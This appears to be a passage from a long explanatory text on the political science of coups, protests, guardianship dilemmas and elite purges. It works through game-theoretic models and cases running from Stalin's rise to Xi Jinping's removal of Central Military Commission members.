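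Singh rejects the view, made popular by the strategist Edward Luttwak, that a coup is a small battle won by the faster, more secretive and more skilful side. He replies that both sides want to govern the country afterwards, so neither wants to wreck it in a civil war, and the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. Officers told him they were unwilling to sacrifice their men for a lost cause. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* uses this finding to explain why coups are rarely bloody.

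Singh spent 300 hours talking to participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. This is evidence against the second view, in which a coup resembles an election and officers support the side they agree with. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he also writes that there is no reason to think military factions hesitate when the public is against them. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* had predicted from opinion polls that Lesotho was unlikely to have another coup. After Singh replied, she conceded that she had been wrong to rely on the polls.

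Like the accounts that Iranians gave after 1979, these interviews may be self-serving.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 gives Singh stronger evidence, because the plotters had far more force than their opponents. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and his allies spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, and at the last moment called off the attack on the parliament building where Yeltsin was.

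### Rank and success

If Singh is right, generals should do better than junior officers, because they can call the meetings and other officers listen to them. His data cover every coup attempt he could identify from 1950 to 2000. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, gives the success rates:

| Leaders of the coup | Coups that succeeded |
|---|---|
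| Top: usually generals | almost 70% |
| Middle: majors, lieutenant-colonels and colonels | just over 40% |
| Bottom: captains and below, including enlisted men | under 30% |

Colonels and majors command the units that do the fighting, so if firepower decided coups, they should do at least as well as generals. The gap between the first two rows therefore supports Singh's argument.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, find a wider gap in their data on 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Coups by officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and those by other officers 29 per cent. The study classifies plotters by membership of this elite because some armies have so many generals that rank means little. For example, it counts Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as non-elite, although a general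 took part, and his 1954 coup as elite, because by then Colonel Nasser sat on the ruling council.

These rates do not give the odds of success for officers who are only considering a coup. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, points out that plotters strike when their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects the risk they will accept. If junior officers accept worse odds than generals, perhaps because they expect to be arrested anyway, they will fail more often even if their rank does not make coordination harder. Singh's data also leave out conspiracies that never reached open action, since, according to Anderson (2016) in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, Singh counts an attempt only if part of the security forces takes explicit action to overthrow the government.

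Turkey's coups mostly fit the pattern. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital and at one point seemed about to capture the presidential complex. The chief of the general staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down rather than start a civil war. The middle-ranking officers who seized power in May 1960 had recruited four generals first, although the chief of the general staff opposed them.

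### When officers will not join the winner

Orbach doubts that beliefs about who will win can fully explain why soldiers and officials change sides. In July 1944, German officers who tried to kill Hitler and take over the government told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Some colleagues believed this until Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Both the plotters and their opponents had assumed that soldiers would not follow anyone else while Hitler lived.

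In February 1936, junior officers occupied part of central Tokyo. Some of the army's leaders seemed sympathetic until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the revolt, after which no one with influence could support the rebels.

The example of the colonel fits both cases. If backing the government were worth more than 10 to him instead of 2, he would stay loyal even if he were certain that the coup would succeed. Loyalty that strong also affects officers who do not share it, because they know that their men or colleagues do. Political belief then works partly through expectations, as Singh claims, but a plotter cannot change that belief with a broadcast. Singh's main cases, seven from Ghana and one from the Soviet Union, may have made political belief look less important than it is.

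The Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 raises a different objection. Singh had argued that street protest was unlikely to stop a coup. In Turkey, the plotters captured the state broadcaster and announced that they had taken over, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country through a mobile phone, crowds surrounded the tanks and the opposition parties condemned the coup. Plotters can no longer expect to silence the other side by seizing a broadcaster, and officers who see a crowd stop a tank have some evidence of who will win.

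In her Strategy Bridge review, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz also argues that the public may matter earlier, because plotters may find it easier to get on the air and sound convincing when soldiers already regard the government as illegitimate. She suggests that the popularity of Jerry Rawlings's government in Ghana may explain why several coups against it failed. Singh did not examine those coups.

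### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army strong enough to protect him, but an army that strong can also overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In the usual account, a foreign enemy or a rebellion makes a coup more likely, because the ruler has to strengthen his army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) object in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who wins a coup still has to defeat the same enemy.

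In their model, the ruler decides how strong to make the army, and its general then decides whether to attempt a coup. An army of strength S beats the ruler's guards, whose strength is 1, with probability S/(S + 1), and an outside threat of size T with probability S/(S + T). Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general and serving loyally is worth b, but he gets nothing if the guards or the enemy defeat him. Attempting a coup lowers his payoff by c regardless of the outcome. His expected payoff is bS/(S + T) if he stays loyal and S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c if he attempts a coup.

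McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with b = 0.25 and c = 0.3. An army of strength 4 would then beat the guards four times in five, and its general's payoffs would be:

| Size of the outside threat | Stays loyal | Attempts a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The larger threat keeps the general loyal. It makes both loyalty and a coup less attractive, but it affects the coup more, because he gains from a coup only if he survives to enjoy power.

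If the ruler knows the size of the threat, he can always prevent a coup. Against a threat of 4, he can safely give the army a strength of 4, which is his best choice given the cost. Against a threat of 1, he would like a strength of 3 but has to stop at about 2.2 to keep the general loyal.

Coups happen in the model because generals know more about the threat than rulers do. A ruler who is confident that the threat has a strength of 4 builds an army nearly that strong, and if the threat's strength turns out to be 1, the general uses the army against him. A ruler who wrongly believes that the threat's strength is 1 keeps a loyal army, but it has only a 35 per cent chance of beating the real threat, instead of 50 per cent.

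McMahon and Slantchev also dispute the common claim that dictators prefer incompetent generals because they are safer. In their model, a ruler does better with a skilled general and a smaller military budget, since skill costs him nothing. He should choose this general from the group that benefits most from his rule, because its members have the least to gain from a coup. This assumes that the ruler can limit a skilled general's power by giving him fewer tanks, which is harder if soldiers follow the general for his skill.

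Other researchers have found that coups are less likely during wars and international crises. This fits the model, because a war leaves little doubt about the threat, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as soldiers being away at the front. Nobody has measured the model's key quantity, the disagreement between ruler and general about the threat. Mali fits the model less well. Its army overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion. McMahon and Slantchev cite this coup as evidence that threats outlast rulers, but it also shows that a visible threat does not always prevent a coup.

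### Declining to save the ruler

In this model, a general has to fight the outside threat whether or not he stages a coup. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that he can also be disloyal by declining to stop an uprising or rebellion. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to risk their lives for the ruler unless the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite, including them.

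The previous example changes if the general can stand aside and keep a payoff of 0.15 under whoever takes over, compared with the 0.25 he has now. Against a threat of 1, he still prefers a coup. Against a threat of 4, loyalty gives him 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stands aside. If the threat grows to 10, loyalty gives him only 0.07. A larger threat therefore protects the ruler from a coup but makes his army more likely to abandon him, unless the general expects nothing from the new regime.

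The army of the Shah of Iran stood aside on 11 February 1979, when its commanders declared it neutral. Soldiers can also stand aside without announcing it, by obeying slowly, as some South Korean troops did in December 2024 when the president sent them into parliament.

Standing aside is a coordination problem for the soldiers too. Officers can punish one soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd, but if the whole battalion refuses, there may be nobody left to punish them. The same applies to officials who ignore an order to arrest someone or falsify a vote count, but it would not apply to armed machines programmed to obey the ruler.

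### Protest as a signal to insiders

Protesters rarely defeat an army, but they can show its officers that the ruler is weak. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) models two linked coordination problems, one among citizens deciding whether to protest and one among elites deciding whether to stage a coup. As in Lohmann's account of Leipzig, the size of a protest reveals what citizens know about the ruler. All the elites can see it, so a protest can cause a coup without defeating the army.

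Casper and Tyson find that elites "overreact" to protest because it is public. The global-games example in which b equals k and all estimates have a standard deviation of 1 illustrates this. Suppose the players are officers, and a large protest lowers the commonly expected strength of the regime from 1 to 0.5. Before the protest, an officer joins a coup only if his private signal of the regime's strength is below about −0.57. The protest raises this cutoff to 0.5. Of the increase, 0.5 comes from the news that the regime is weaker. The other 0.57, more than half, arises because each officer knows that his colleagues have seen the same protest and become readier to act.

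This is compatible with Singh's claim that public opinion does not decide coups. Officers cannot see hatred that citizens hide, as in Kuran's theory. A crowd shows how many people would take a risk, which even a published poll does not. Baker and colleagues find that countries with more protest have more coup attempts. This also supports Casper and Tyson, but it does not show that protest works by informing elites, because bad economic conditions, for example, could anger both the public and the army.

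Johnson and Thyne argue in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* that protests solve the plotters' coordination problem, make a coup look legitimate, and make foreign governments less likely to punish its leaders. They expect these effects to be strongest when protests are nonviolent or take place near the capital.

Protesters whose uprising sets off a coup may not get what they wanted. Albrecht and colleagues cite a finding by two of them that such coups are less likely to lead to democracy than other coups. The officers often act to protect the regime by removing its leader, or to reverse a political opening, as in Egypt in 2013. Coups by officers outside the political elite roughly double the chance of a transition to democracy, while coups by elite officers have no clear effect.

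### Syria, Madagascar and Iran

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked government territory near Aleppo in northern Syria. Government forces lost Aleppo within days and Hama on 5 December. The rebels took Homs and then Damascus on the night of 7 December, and by the next morning President Bashar al-Assad had fled to Russia. Many soldiers had taken off their uniforms and gone home. The prime minister, Mohammad Ghazi al-Jalali, stayed in Damascus and offered to work with the new authorities.

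Nobody staged a coup against Assad, as McMahon and Slantchev would expect of an army facing a serious threat, but few units fought hard for him. Each time a city fell, the next garrison learned that the rebels were strong and that other soldiers were not resisting. Everyone also knew that Assad's allies could not rescue him as they had in the 2010s, because Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. On 4 December Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half, but a raise is worth little to soldiers who expect their ruler to fall.

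Paine's argument fits the army's behaviour but not its motives. Many senior officers belonged to Assad's Alawite minority and had good reason to fear a victory by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which had once been al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. The new authorities dissolved the army in January 2025. Yet the fear that should have kept these officers loyal did not make them fight. They may have decided that the war was already lost, in which case fighting on would only have made their position worse. Conscripts had less to fear from the rebels and could simply leave, and once they did, their commanders no longer had a choice about whether to fight.

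Protests over water and power cuts began in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, on 25 September 2025. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government four days later, but the protests continued. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army corps that handles personnel and administration, though news reports often call it an elite unit, urged other troops to refuse orders to shoot and joined the protesters in the city centre. The next day, CAPSAT officers declared that they controlled all the armed forces and named a new army chief, whom the minister for the armed forces accepted. Rajoelina left the country. On 14 October, parliament impeached him, and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power. Randrianirina became president three days later.

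This is close to the coup Singh describes. A small unit claimed to speak for the whole army, nobody contradicted it, and the claim came true. The unit's 2009 mutiny had also helped bring Rajoelina to power, so other officers had reason to expect that another CAPSAT mutiny would succeed. A colonel's coup succeeds less than half the time in Singh's figures, but more than two weeks of protest in the capital probably improved the odds, as Casper and Tyson's theory implies. The case fits less well with Singh's view that civilians hardly matter during a coup, because the soldiers began by joining a crowd.

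Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their businesses over the collapse of the currency. They spread across the country and drew their largest crowds on 8 January 2026. The government cut off the internet that day, and its forces killed very large numbers of protesters that night and the next. It later acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more. No sizeable unit is known to have changed sides in January, and the protests did not bring down the government.

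Paine's theory explains this best. The Revolutionary Guards are separate from the regular army and have their own command and large business interests. Their officers could expect to lose both under a new regime, and perhaps to stand trial. The Guards had also fired on protesters in earlier years, most heavily in 2019 and 2022, and the government had survived. Anyone thinking of refusing orders therefore had good reason to expect others would obey.

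The blackout may have helped the regime in the way Chwe's work on common knowledge suggests, by keeping people in one city from seeing the crowds in another. But it came after eleven days in which officers could watch the protests spread, and the regime's intelligence services presumably still knew how large the protests were. If large protests make elites overreact, some sign of a split at the top should have appeared in those days. Casper and Tyson's theory can explain why none did only if the elite already believed the ruler was strong or thought they would fall with him.

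## Purges and the consolidation of personal power

A ruler may purge even the ministers and officers who support him because they expect to lose power if he does. A purge is the removal of members of the ruling group by the leader or by the rest of the group. In the cabinet of ten, where it takes six ministers to remove the leader, he is safe once he has replaced five ministers with people who will never move against him. But he has to remove the first few while the rest could still stop him, and very often they let him.

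### Contested and established autocrats

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who has agreed to share power with a ruling coalition. No court can enforce the agreement, because any court that strong would be a rival to them all. The dictator can use his position to take more than his share, for example by giving key posts to his own followers. His allies can deter him only by threatening a coup, but they observe his actions imperfectly. They may be unable to tell whether a new police chief is a sensible appointment or part of a power grab.

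In this invented example, a ruler holds 30 per cent of the power in the regime, and each successful grab adds 10 percentage points. The probability that a coup succeeds equals the share of power he does not hold. His allies gain 6 if it succeeds and lose 4 if it fails, so they need a better than 40 per cent chance of success to benefit on average. They notice half of his grabs and attempt a coup each time they notice one.

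| Ruler's share of power before the grab | Chance that a coup would succeed | Chance that he survives the grab |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 65% |
| 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

About one ruler in three survives all three power grabs. He then holds 60 per cent of the power, and a coup has only a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. His allies no longer gain by attempting one, even when they see exactly what he is doing. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the threat of a coup can still restrain the ruler, and "established" once it cannot. An established autocrat can still lose power to a popular revolt, a foreign army or old age.

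If the allies noticed every power grab, only 6 per cent of these rulers would survive all three, and a ruler who knew this would probably not try. Allies who cannot see clearly also sometimes rebel against a ruler who has kept his word.

Svolik uses the model to explain why some dictators last a few months and others for decades. Two rulers who start with the same power can stay in office for very different lengths of time because one ruler's allies happened to notice an early power grab. The model also implies that the risk of a coup falls the longer a ruler survives. But the data would show this decline even if no ruler gained power, because the weakest are ousted early and the stronger ones remain. How long dictators last is therefore weaker evidence for the model than direct evidence of how power changed hands inside a regime.

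Svolik (2012) later distinguished this conflict between a dictator and his elite from the one between a dictator and the masses. A ruler may win one and lose the other, as the Shah of Iran did when crowds drove him out even though he had no rival within his government.

### What a council lets allies see

Many dictators keep a politburo, ruling council or parliament, although such bodies seem to limit their power. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, note that most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party. They argue that regular meetings under fixed rules help allies check whether the ruler is keeping his side of the bargain, and that this can benefit the ruler too.

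In their model, a ruler too weak to govern alone promises his allies a share of the benefits of office. In a crisis there is nothing to share, so an ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether the ruler has cheated him. If four years in five are good and the ruler cheats in one good year out of ten, an ally who gets nothing should put the chance that he has been cheated at about 29 per cent. Allies who rebelled every time they got nothing would usually be punishing an honest ruler, but if they never rebelled, he could cheat in every good year. A council that sees the accounts lets allies know whether they have been cheated, and a ruler who stops calling its meetings reveals that he is cheating.

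This works only if the allies would actually rebel. Boix and Svolik treat the rebellion as a global game in which the allies are unsure what a challenger would give them, rather than how strong the ruler is. A rebel gets the challenger's offer either way, but pays a penalty if the rebellion fails. By the same reasoning as for the marginal attacker, an ally rebels when he expects the offer to exceed

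(share of allies needed) × (what the ruler pays him + penalty for a failed rebellion).

Suppose a rebellion requires the support of 80 per cent of the ruler's allies, the ruler has promised each of them 1, and the challenger's offer could be anything from −1 to 3. Keeping the promise uses up 30 per cent of the ruler's benefits of office, and he considers only this year's benefits.

| Penalty for a failed rebellion | Chance of rebellion if he pays | Chance if he openly cheats | What he can expect if he pays | What he can expect if he cheats |
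|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 65% | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 15% | 35% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The ruler does better to pay under the lower penalty and to cheat under the higher one, even though everyone can see him cheat. Allies can learn from a council that the ruler has robbed them, but the council cannot make them strong enough to respond. Boix and Svolik therefore predict that rulers will abandon councils when the balance of power shifts sharply in their favour.

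Their data on legislatures fit this. Export concentration and the end of the Cold War both affected whether dictatorships had a legislature, in the direction they expected, though export concentration is only an indirect measure of how power is divided between ruler and allies. They also find that leaders with a legislature last longer and are less likely to fall in an economic downturn, but the causation could run the other way, since a ruler who feels secure can more safely allow one.

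A rival theory holds that councils work by helping a ruler's allies act together. In a simplified version of a 2008 model by the economist Roger Myerson, a ruler needs two notables. He survives for certain if both help him and three times in four if only one does. Survival is worth 6 to him, and each notable's pay costs 2. If the notables cannot see each other's pay, he gets 6 − 4 = 2 by paying both and 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 by paying one and cheating the other, so he cheats. A council where both see who has been paid lets them desert him together if he cheats either, so he pays both. The ruler also gains, because without the council neither notable would have trusted him enough to help. If he could survive nine times in ten with only one of them, the council would make no difference, because each would prefer to help him even if he had cheated the other.

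Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations can decide something as dangerous as a rebellion, and put more weight on who holds power. But their account is closer to Myerson's than this suggests, because their model assumes that everyone knows what the ruler has paid everyone else, and Myerson's council provides the same knowledge. If the allies learned of the theft separately, they would be in the position of the ministers with the sealed envelopes.

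A ruler who wants more power has a reason to deal with his allies one by one, because he can then set them against each other, though he risks losing power altogether. Ruling through a working council is safer but gives him few chances to extend his control.

### Three, four, five and six

Svolik's model treats the coalition as a single actor, so it leaves out the possibility that members will turn on each other. In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin ask who survives in a ruling group whose members can eliminate one another and cannot make binding promises. In their model, each member has a known amount of power. Any set of members with more than half of the group's total power can expel the others, who lose everything. Those who remain share the benefits in proportion to their power, and can then expel each other by the same rule.

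A ruling coalition might have three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them hold more than half of the total of 12, so they can expel the third. But if the two weaker members expelled the strongest, the one with 4 would hold more than half of the remaining 7 and would expel the other. The weaker member of any pair foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay.

Unequal power protects the three members here. If all three had the same power, two could expel the third and neither could then expel the other, so the third would have no protection. Constitutions that give three officers equal rank may therefore be less stable than they look, at least in a group where only power matters.

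If a member with a power of 6 joins, the total becomes 18, and the members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 together have 12. These three already know that their coalition is stable, so they can expel the strongest member without fear of a further purge among themselves.

| Member's power | Share of benefits if all four stay | Share after the 6 is expelled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 25% |
| 4 | 22% | 33% |
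| 5 | 28% | 42% |
| 6 | 33% | 0 |

Any three of the four members could form a stable group, but the three weakest do best together because their combined power is smallest, so each has a larger share of it. They therefore purge the strongest member. A minister in such a group is safer if he looks modest.

Suppose the member with strength 5 then grows to 8 without the others noticing, perhaps because he controls appointments. He is now stronger than the members with 3 and 4 combined, so he expels them both and rules alone. If the member with 6 had still been there, the 8 would have been only 8 out of a total of 21, so the other three could have expelled him. When the two weakest members helped remove the strongest, they lost the only colleague who could have helped them against the next strongest.

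If they had foreseen the 5's growth in time, they would have done better to keep the 6 and expel the 5. Once the 6 is gone, foresight no longer helps. The 3 and the 4 could still expel the 5 before he grows, but the 4 would then expel the 3. The 3 loses his place either way, but keeps it longer by waiting.

The model makes purges look simpler than they are. It treats power as a single number that everyone knows, though real politicians have to guess at it, and it assumes that expelled members have no friends left in the group.

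### Why elites consent to purges that later reach them

The simplest reason to consent to a purge is that it leaves vacant posts and more to share. The 3 in the example raises his share by half. Consenting is a sound decision if the remaining group is stable, and most members of most ruling groups have probably had some reason to think theirs was.

Whether the survivors of a purge gain depends on how easily the ruler can replace them. In the selectorate theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2003), a ruler needs the support of a coalition chosen from a larger pool. Suppose he has revenue of 100, a pool of 1,000 people and a coalition of 100. A challenger can promise his supporters 1 each, but a defector has only a one in ten chance of a place in the new coalition, so the ruler can keep his coalition loyal by paying each member 0.1. If he cuts the coalition to 50, the challenger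 can promise 2 each, but the chance of a place falls to one in twenty, so the ruler still needs to pay each member only 0.1. He now keeps 95 instead of 90, and the survivors get nothing extra.

*And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) opens with Machiavelli's distinction between princes who govern through servants, who owe their rank to the prince, and princes who govern with barons, who do not. The members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are barons, while the members of Bueno de Mesquita's coalition are closer to servants. A baron who helps the ruler replace other barons with servants may gain a share of the first vacancy, then find that the ruler can keep him loyal by giving him much less.

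A ruler's allies often have an excuse for underestimating how much his power has grown. They see only part of what he does, as Svolik assumes, and the ruler has every reason to hide the rest. They have less excuse when his office plainly lets him choose who gets other offices, because his power will then grow even if he does nothing unusual.

Some consent because they care mostly about the next few years. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), members who put little weight on the future can agree to eliminations that a more patient group would refuse. With the shares in the table, the 3 can choose between 17 per cent for good and 25 per cent until his own purge. If he expects that purge in ten years, he should take the larger share when he discounts the future by more than about 10 per cent a year. An official who already has a one in ten chance each year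 of losing his post to illness or scandal meets this condition without being reckless. If he expects the purge in five years, the threshold is about 20 per cent.

Officials may denounce a colleague in a purge even when they gain nothing from his fall, because silence looks like sympathy. An official who thinks the others will join in is safer joining in too, whatever he privately believes, and his speech adds to the apparent unanimity that frightens the next speaker. This is preference falsification within the elite. Each speaker may be acting rationally, yet together they destroy the only group that could have protected them. Patience and foresight would not be enough to prevent this, because an official who had both would still need to know that enough others would stay silent.

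A ruling group can also be so large that free riding keeps its members from resisting. But a large group takes longer to purge, which gives its members more time to notice a pattern in the removals.

Of these reasons, only the misjudged growth is clearly a mistake. The others can lead well-informed people to agree to a process that ends with their own removal, so teaching elites about earlier purges would not by itself prevent the next one. They lack a way to bind themselves to defend each other. A ruler who replaced his enforcers with machines would not need even their consent, and dismissing them would be a final purge.

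### When dictators purge

Sudduth (2017), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that purging is most dangerous when a dictator most fears a coup, because the intended victims can still stage one first, and that a dictator should instead purge when his elite is temporarily unable to remove him. Sudduth identifies one such time as the period just after a ruler has taken power in a successful coup, when another coup is unlikely to succeed, and finds that dictators are more likely to purge their armed forces then.

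Sudduth's account matches Svolik's picture of a ruler who takes power when he can get away with it. On this account, a ruler may arrest several generals because his position is secure, though many observers would take the arrests as a sign that he is in trouble.

A failed coup gives a ruler another opportunity to gain personal power, because it exposes his enemies and leaves their friends frightened and leaderless. *The Rush to Personalize* covers dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, and finds that rulers rapidly gain personal power after failed coups. Failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil war, which come from outside the ruling group, had no such effect. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that any dangerous event leads a ruler to take more power.

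Purges are part of the researchers' measure of personal power, so the result might have meant only that rulers punish plotters. In the appendix, the researchers therefore test the measure's eight components separately, including military purges, personal control of the security services, personal control of appointments to high office and the creation of a paramilitary force. They conclude that purges do not drive their result. If so, a failed coup increases the ruler's personal power in ways that go beyond punishing the plotters.

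Easton and Siverson (2018) found that leaders who purged after a failed coup stayed in power longer than those who did not. This is weaker evidence that purges work than it seems, because only strong rulers can purge, and they might have lasted longer anyway. The same problem affects Sudduth's result to some extent. Researchers cannot observe the risk of a coup directly, so they infer it from things such as how recently the ruler took power.

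In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews collected data on elites in 16 autocratic regimes between 1922 and 2020. They found that rulers were more likely to purge the "first generation", those already in the elite when the ruler came to power, than people who joined later. The first generation could bargain for their places when the ruler was weak and, like Machiavelli's barons, had connections he did not give them. These findings fit the ruling-coalition model, in which strength makes a member a target, although 16 regimes is a small number and the study could only include regimes with good enough records.

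### Stalin, 1923–38

Joseph Stalin's rise is the standard case of a ruler consolidating personal power. Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk's view that supreme power in the Soviet Union took only two forms, oligarchy and dictatorship, and that dictatorship existed only under Stalin. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922, and the post let him influence appointments throughout the country.

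In a note of 4 January 1923, the ailing Vladimir Lenin urged the party to replace Stalin as general secretary. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, prominent members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had allied with Stalin against Leon Trotsky. Trotsky had led the Red Army in the civil war and seemed the most likely to rule alone. When party leaders discussed Lenin's note in May 1924, four months after his death, Zinoviev and Kamenev spoke in favour of keeping Stalin.

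In January 1925, Trotsky gave up the war ministry. Zinoviev and Kamenev wanted to punish him further, but Stalin objected. He told the party congress that December that cutting people off was contagious, and that if the party cut off one person today and another tomorrow, nobody would be left. By then he had allied with Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky. Kamenev told the congress that Stalin was not fit to lead, but the delegates, many of whom owed their posts to Stalin's officials, backed the leadership by 559 votes to 65.

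In 1926, Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Trotsky, three years too late. All three lost their Politburo seats that year, and the party expelled them at the end of 1927.

In 1928 Stalin turned against Bukharin's group over the forced collection of grain. That July Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev, who no longer had any power. According to Kamenev's notes, Bukharin complained that two Politburo members, Kliment Voroshilov and Mikhail Kalinin, had deserted him at the last moment. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929, Tomsky in July 1930 and Rykov that December.

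After an assassin killed the Leningrad party chief, Sergei Kirov, in December 1934, the courts imprisoned Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in August 1936 they condemned both to death. They condemned Bukharin and Rykov to death in March 1938. By then the terror had spread to people who had never opposed Stalin. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, said in his secret speech of 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

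The years up to 1930 fit the ruling-coalition model closely. Trotsky was, or seemed to be, the strongest member of the leadership, and his rivals combined to remove him. They underestimated how fast Stalin would gain power through appointments, and by the time they saw it, the colleague who could have tipped the balance against him was already out of power. Stalin kept a majority at each step by never moving against everyone at once.

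The model fits the later years less well. By 1934, none of the people Stalin later killed could have removed him without the help of many others, and the model gives an established autocrat no reason to kill his own supporters. His motives are unclear from the records. He may have feared that his supporters would unite against him if war came, which would fit Sudduth's idea that autocrats purge the elite while it is weak. He may also have believed the confessions his police extracted.

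In the 1920s, a defeated Bolshevik leader lost his post and perhaps his party membership, but could hope to return, as Zinoviev and Kamenev did in 1928. By the standards of 1925, Zinoviev and Bukharin were making a bad gamble with their careers when they supported Stalin against a rival, but they did not expect to be risking their lives. Their worst mistake was underestimating how much they could lose. A model that assigns the loser a fixed loss leaves out this mistake.

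The clearest examples of denunciation come from 1937. That February a commission of the Central Committee debated what to do with Bukharin and Rykov. The minutes, which Getty and Naumov published in *The Road to Terror* (1999), show six members in favour of trying and shooting them. Stalin proposed the milder-sounding step of handing them to the secret police. One of the six, General Iona Yakir, was shot within four months, and another, the youth leader Alexander Kosarev, within two years. Eight senior officers tried Yakir and seven other commanders in June 1937. By the end of 1938 four of the eight had been executed, and a fifth had died in prison.

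Yet Voroshilov, Kalinin and Vyacheslav Molotov, three of the five Politburo members who stayed with Stalin against Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, kept high office throughout the terror. Of the other two, one died in 1935 and one was shot in 1938. A Politburo member considering only his own prospects would have been right to side with Stalin in 1928.

The Politburo's formal meetings became rare in the second half of the 1930s, as Boix and Svolik's theory predicts for a ruler whose allies can no longer threaten him. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors restored regular meetings, and in 1964 they used one to dismiss Khrushchev.

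### The Chinese military command under Xi

In November 2012, Xi Jinping became head of the Chinese Communist Party and chairman of its Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The dates and charges below come from official announcements by the party, which punishes dissent, and the evidence behind them is secret.

| Date | Event | Official charge |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Party expels Xu Caihou, a former vice-chairman of the commission | Bribery |
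| July 2015 | Party expels Guo Boxiong, another former vice-chairman | Bribery |
| October 2017 | Party congress cuts the commission from 11 members to 7 | None |
| October 2023 | Li Shangfu, a commission member, loses the post of defence minister | None given at the time |
| June 2024 | Party expels Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe | Bribery, and in Wei's case disloyalty |
| November 2024 | Defence ministry suspends Miao Hua, who ran the commission's political work | Serious violations of discipline |
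| October 2025 | Party expels Miao, the vice-chairman He Weidong and seven other senior officers | Violations of discipline and crimes involving very large sums |
| January 2026 | Defence ministry announces an investigation of the senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli | Serious violations of discipline and law |

Xi formed a new seven-member commission in October 2022. After the announcement of 24 January 2026, only he and Zhang Shengmin, the officer in charge of discipline, remained in good standing.

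The official case against Li had been mostly about money. But the day after the announcement about Zhang Youxia and Liu, the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, accused them of gravely undermining the system that gives the chairman final authority over the armed forces. So the party presented their removal as partly a matter of power.

Outside observers disagree about why Xi purged his generals. Some think corruption was the main reason, at least in the earlier cases. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence agencies had found graft in the missile forces serious enough to make Xi less likely to consider major military action soon. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026, citing people familiar with a closed briefing for senior officers, that the party had accused Zhang of passing nuclear secrets to the United States. Other analysts suspect a dispute over how quickly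 the army should prepare for a war over Taiwan, or think Zhang had become too powerful. None of these observers has seen the files, and more than one explanation may be true, since a ruler who knows most of his generals take bribes can choose which to prosecute.

The ruling-coalition model offers one reading of the last two rows. Observers often linked He and Miao to a group of officers who had served in Fujian province, and Zhang to a rival network. The fall of He and Miao in October 2025 left Zhang as the strongest general in the country, and three months later he fell too. Zhang was also the closest thing on the commission to a baron, as a combat veteran and the son of a general who had fought alongside Xi's father. But outsiders only infer that the networks were rivals, and they don't know whether Zhang supported the earlier purge.

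Sudduth's argument fits at least as well. No one has produced good evidence of a coup attempt, and Xi removed the most senior officers of a very large army without visible resistance. Under Svolik's definition, an established autocrat can do this. The purges may also be a response to the guardianship dilemma, though they deprive the army of experienced commanders.

The removal of He, Miao and Li is harder to explain as the defeat of rivals, because Xi had promoted all three himself. He may have misjudged them, or he may have failed to foresee how powerful they would become in office, as players 3 and 4 did with player 5. Preference falsification also harms the ruler. Generals who owe him their careers will all profess loyalty, so he cannot tell from their words which of them mean it. Closer surveillance might tell him more and so make purges more precise.

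## Gradual entrenchment and constitutional limits

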